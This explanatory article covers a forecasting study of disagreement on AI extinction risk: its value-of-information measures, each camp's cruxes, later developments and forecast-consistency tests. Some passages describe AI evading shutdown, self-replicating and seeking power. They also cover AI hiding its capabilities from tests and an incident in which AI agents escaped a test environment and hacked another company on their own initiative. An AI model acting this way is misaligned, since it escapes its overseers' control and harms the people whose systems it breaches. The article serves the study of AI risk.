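Percentage points make small probabilities look unimportant. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, yet it counts for less than a move from 15% to 18%. In the study described below, the researchers therefore used a logarithmic measure, the value of information (VOI). If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" on the crux, then

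VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Using base-10 logarithms, the question in the first example has a VOI of 0.0058. This is about 7% of the VOI of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is 0.086 for the same forecaster.

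A second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is for two people who disagree. Their disagreement D is the sum of the two divergences, KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), where a and b are their estimates. Then

VOD = D now − (P(C) × D if yes + P(not C) × D if no).

The two people may also disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so P(C) comes from the geometric mean of their odds. They should expect to disagree less once they know the answer if the VOD is positive, and more if it is negative.

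### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The measures come from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament had changed neither side's views much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in December 2025.

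The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Most came through recommendations, the first of them from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks both groups read, argued in an online forum and met in pairs for about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

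The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This excludes disempowerment unless the population or the economy also collapses, so the results are closer to estimates of extinction than to p(doom) in its broadest sense.

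The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Another of the six went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave people alive. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

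Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that they or their opponent had changed beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars who run new studies together also get new data, whereas the AI forecasters mostly got each other's arguments.

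### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had failed to understand each other. At the end of the project, both groups could summarise the other side's main arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out an argument from the concerned participants' own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Someone who overlooks this argument will see the concerned case as a long chain of unlikely steps. The evidence against misunderstanding therefore seems moderate, as in the report's summary, rather than "strong", as in its conclusion.

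The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but their disagreement on any single question about the next few years explained no more than a small part of the gap.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (sceptics gave this a 90% chance, the concerned group 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected robotics to lag behind and many important tasks to still require people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

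The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about severe harm from AI or its misuse over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a world in which people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When severe harm happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
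| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The rows are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly. The two groups do agree in the last row, but only to a limited extent. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%, but the sceptics thought a miserable world created by human misuse was more likely than the concerned group did. Also, nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Still, the sceptics clearly don't think AI is safe, and one of them called even a 1% risk high.

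The last explanation was a difference in worldview that went beyond AI. The sceptics expected slow change and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned participants reasoned from what had happened to other species when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

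Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments more in general. One said the group might trust them only when the subject is AI, which would be special pleading. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to argue from theory, whatever their usual preference. A third thought that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. The tournament results weaken that point, because the institute found almost no relationship between accuracy on short-range questions and lower long-range estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues want to test whether the same people also differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments on other subjects.

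### The questions that mattered to each camp

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers chose 33 to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each. All but one of these concerned events by 2030.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication effectively, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

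| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance of a "yes". Knowing the answer should remove 5.35% of their disagreement on the logarithmic measure. The researchers convert this to about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

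A "yes" would increase the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would reduce it, because several more years without such a finding would reassure Yael. They should expect to agree slightly more only because "no" is more likely.

Other participants would react very differently to a "yes". Kim, a sceptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI able to spread like a virus by 2030 would make the following 70 years look dangerous. Ume, who is concerned, would fall from 60% to 3%, below Kim's new estimate. Ume reasoned that a dangerous and highly capable system would hide these abilities, so one that demonstrated them in a test would probably be aligned.

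Apart from this question, the camps had little in common. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all in response to the alignment researchers, so this question would widen the gap between the groups. Presumably participants thought that whatever had persuaded their peers would persuade them too, rather than planning to copy them.

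The sceptics' other leading cruxes included the development of a technology that could kill everyone, an AI system influencing an election on its own initiative, and developers having to shut down a system that sought power. The concerned group cared more about a theoretical solution to alignment and war between major powers.

Several popular topics had no value as evidence for the median member of either group, including American economic growth above 4% a year, a partisan split over AI, and a legal requirement to test AI before release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, who put the risk at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance of deadly cyberattacks and widespread use of AI in the costliest attacks, but would have kept the 3% estimate whether or not this happened.

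For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Vincent thought such growth would require AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and would go up to 60%. Stella would go down to 1%, noting that the question counted only production under human control, so people would evidently have learned to control very powerful systems.

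These conditional forecasts may be unreliable. The concerned group's median estimate if two escalating AI disasters happened by 2030 was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Each group had only 11 people, so most of the rankings could also change with different participants.

Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their estimates. The median concerned participant expected new American AI policies to make only a modest difference, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had started to pay attention to AI.

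### What has happened to the cruxes since

The question about autonomous replication remains open. Answering yes requires a finding that leading models have all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but that doesn't meet the requirement.

The incident should nevertheless make a "yes" by 2030 look more likely than the sceptics' 1% and probably more likely than the concerned group's 25%. Forecasters can update on a question before it is resolved. If Yael now gave a "yes" a 60% chance and nothing else had changed, the overall estimate would rise from 22.9% to about 26% (0.6 × 30.5% + 0.4 × 19.4%). Blake's would stay at about 0.2%.

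The researchers also calculated how much the sceptics would learn from this question if the concerned group were right about how likely a "yes" is. The median value of the answer rose about 120-fold. Sceptics who expected to learn almost nothing from the next few years could therefore learn far more than they expected, though even a "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to about 1%.

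Another of the sceptics' cruxes may be closer to resolving "yes". The question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, which includes hacking on its own initiative. Sceptics put the chance at 5% and the concerned group at 30%. OpenAI's agents seem to have hacked on their own initiative, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its newest models, which isn't clearly an attempt to disable the system responsible.

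A third question, which mattered much less, asks whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an open problem on Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The answer is probably yes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but the answer still depends on a panel's judgement that AI supplied the key pieces. In 2023 the sceptics put the chance of a "yes" at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 10%. Neither group's median risk estimate would change much. The sceptics' estimate would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no", and the concerned group's would be 20% after a "yes" and 24% after a "no".

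Nothing suggests that three of the five named alignment researchers have halved their estimates. Two of the five, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, were still warning about loss of control in 2026. If neither has halved his estimate by 2030, the total can reach three only if all the others have halved theirs.

It is harder to tell whether the participants themselves have changed their minds, because their published forecasts date from 2023. Comparisons with other groups don't help much. The LEAP experts gave a 5% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, less than half the figure the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, but the two panels had different members, chosen differently. Geoffrey Hinton's range hasn't changed since 2024, and the AI Futures Project's large update in November concerned only when powerful AI will arrive.

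The evidence is clearer on narrower risks. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported forecasts from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI had already crossed one critical threshold that most of the experts had not expected it to reach before 2030. Anyone who had made their estimate conditional on that threshold should have raised that estimate.

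The institute's chief executive wrote in a discussion of *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that superforecasters and experts have so far been fairly close on AI's contribution to biological and cyber risks. This suggests that the two groups can agree about specific dangers that people can partly test. They may still disagree about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

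### The consistency test

A rational forecaster can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% today and expects to put it at 10% next year already has reason to believe the higher number, and should raise the estimate now.

One of the sceptics noticed this during the study. The participant started at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, but saw about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the estimate, and thought that any change would almost certainly be upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low," the participant said. The participant multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again, admitting that there was little logic in the second change. The suspicion was right, because even a 50% chance of a threefold rise would contribute 1.5 times the current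 estimate to the average future estimate, which should equal the current one.

The rule doesn't require rises and falls to be equally likely. Someone whose estimate is 20% might reasonably expect many small falls as years pass without disaster, balanced by a small chance of a large rise. So although all six concerned participants who changed their estimates lowered them, this isn't a sign of irrationality, especially since several were responding to the same political news.

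The same reasoning limits how likely a low estimate is to rise a lot. The chance that a consistent estimate will ever reach a higher level is at most the current estimate divided by that level. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. At 0.12%, the chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20% is at most 0.6%. This is partly why no crux looked very powerful to the sceptics. If one had a good chance of raising their estimates a lot, those estimates should already have been higher.

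In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin extended this reasoning from the direction of changes to their size. They measured a forecaster's uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. For a rational forecaster,

expected sum of squared changes = expected reduction in p(1 − p).

In the first example, the expected squared change is 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016. The uncertainty starts at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and falls on average to 0.0459, also a drop of 0.0016. A forecaster whose squared changes regularly add up to more than the reduction in uncertainty is overreacting to news. If they regularly add up to less, the forecaster is underreacting.

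Joseph Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% in May 2022. Taking the second figure as 10%, the squared change is 0.0025, while his uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose from 0.0475 to 0.09. The squared change has to match the fall in uncertainty only on average, over many forecasters or many changes. A consistent forecaster who starts at 5% can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 10% at some point. Carlsmith's doubling is therefore unremarkable, and would be a mistake only if he had expected it in 2021.

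His moods, which moved his central estimate between 1% and 10%, are more of a problem. Each nine-point swing adds 0.0081 to the sum of squared changes. If he starts at 5%, the expected sum until the outcome is known is only 0.0475. Six swings would therefore add up to slightly more than he should expect over about half a century, even if he had learned nothing about AI. A forecaster with this problem would do better to average estimates recorded on many different days.

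The test works only if the event and the deadline stay the same. If Evan Hubinger repeats "within the next decade" in 2028, he will be talking about a different decade, so a change in his number won't necessarily mean he has changed his mind.

### Events to watch

Most of the figures below are the 2023 groups' median estimates of catastrophe by 2100, first if the event happens by 2030 and then if it doesn't. They indicate the direction of each event's effect more reliably than its size, because the two medians may come from different people. The last two rows have no figures because the study didn't ask about those events.

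| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | Up: 1% if yes, 0.1% if no | Up for most: 25% if yes, 23% if no | Sceptics would see a demonstration of a danger they knew only from theory. Some concerned forecasters would be reassured that the tests work. |
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | Up: 0.25% or 0.1% | Up: 32% or 22% | People would have failed to contain a dangerous system, though the shock might also bring better safeguards. |
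| The computing power needed for the best result in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | Up: 0.3% or 0.1% | Up: 32% or 23% | AI would probably be improving itself, leaving less time to respond. |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | Up: 0.75% or 0.19% | No change: 25% either way | Sceptics doubt that anything could kill everyone. Concerned forecasters mostly assume that advanced AI could. |
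| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | No change: 0.1% either way | Down: 2% or 24% | Concerned forecasters see alignment as the central problem. Sceptics give theoretical results little weight. |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | Slightly down: 0.09% or 0.1% | Down: 9% or 22% | A pause would give people time and prove that governments can cooperate. |
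| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | Down: 0.05% or 0.11% | Down: 10% or 26% | Powerful AI would probably arrive later, with more time to prepare. |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | Up: 0.2% or 0.12% | Up: 40% or 19% | Governments at war would have less patience for safety tests and less reason to cooperate. |
| Outside testers find that safety training still works in far more capable models that believe their actions are real | Slightly down | Down | Good behaviour would be harder to explain as a response to being tested. |
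| Investigators find that AI agents have run a hidden operation inside a company for months | Up | Up, but by less for those who expected it | Sceptics rely on people noticing and containing failures early. |
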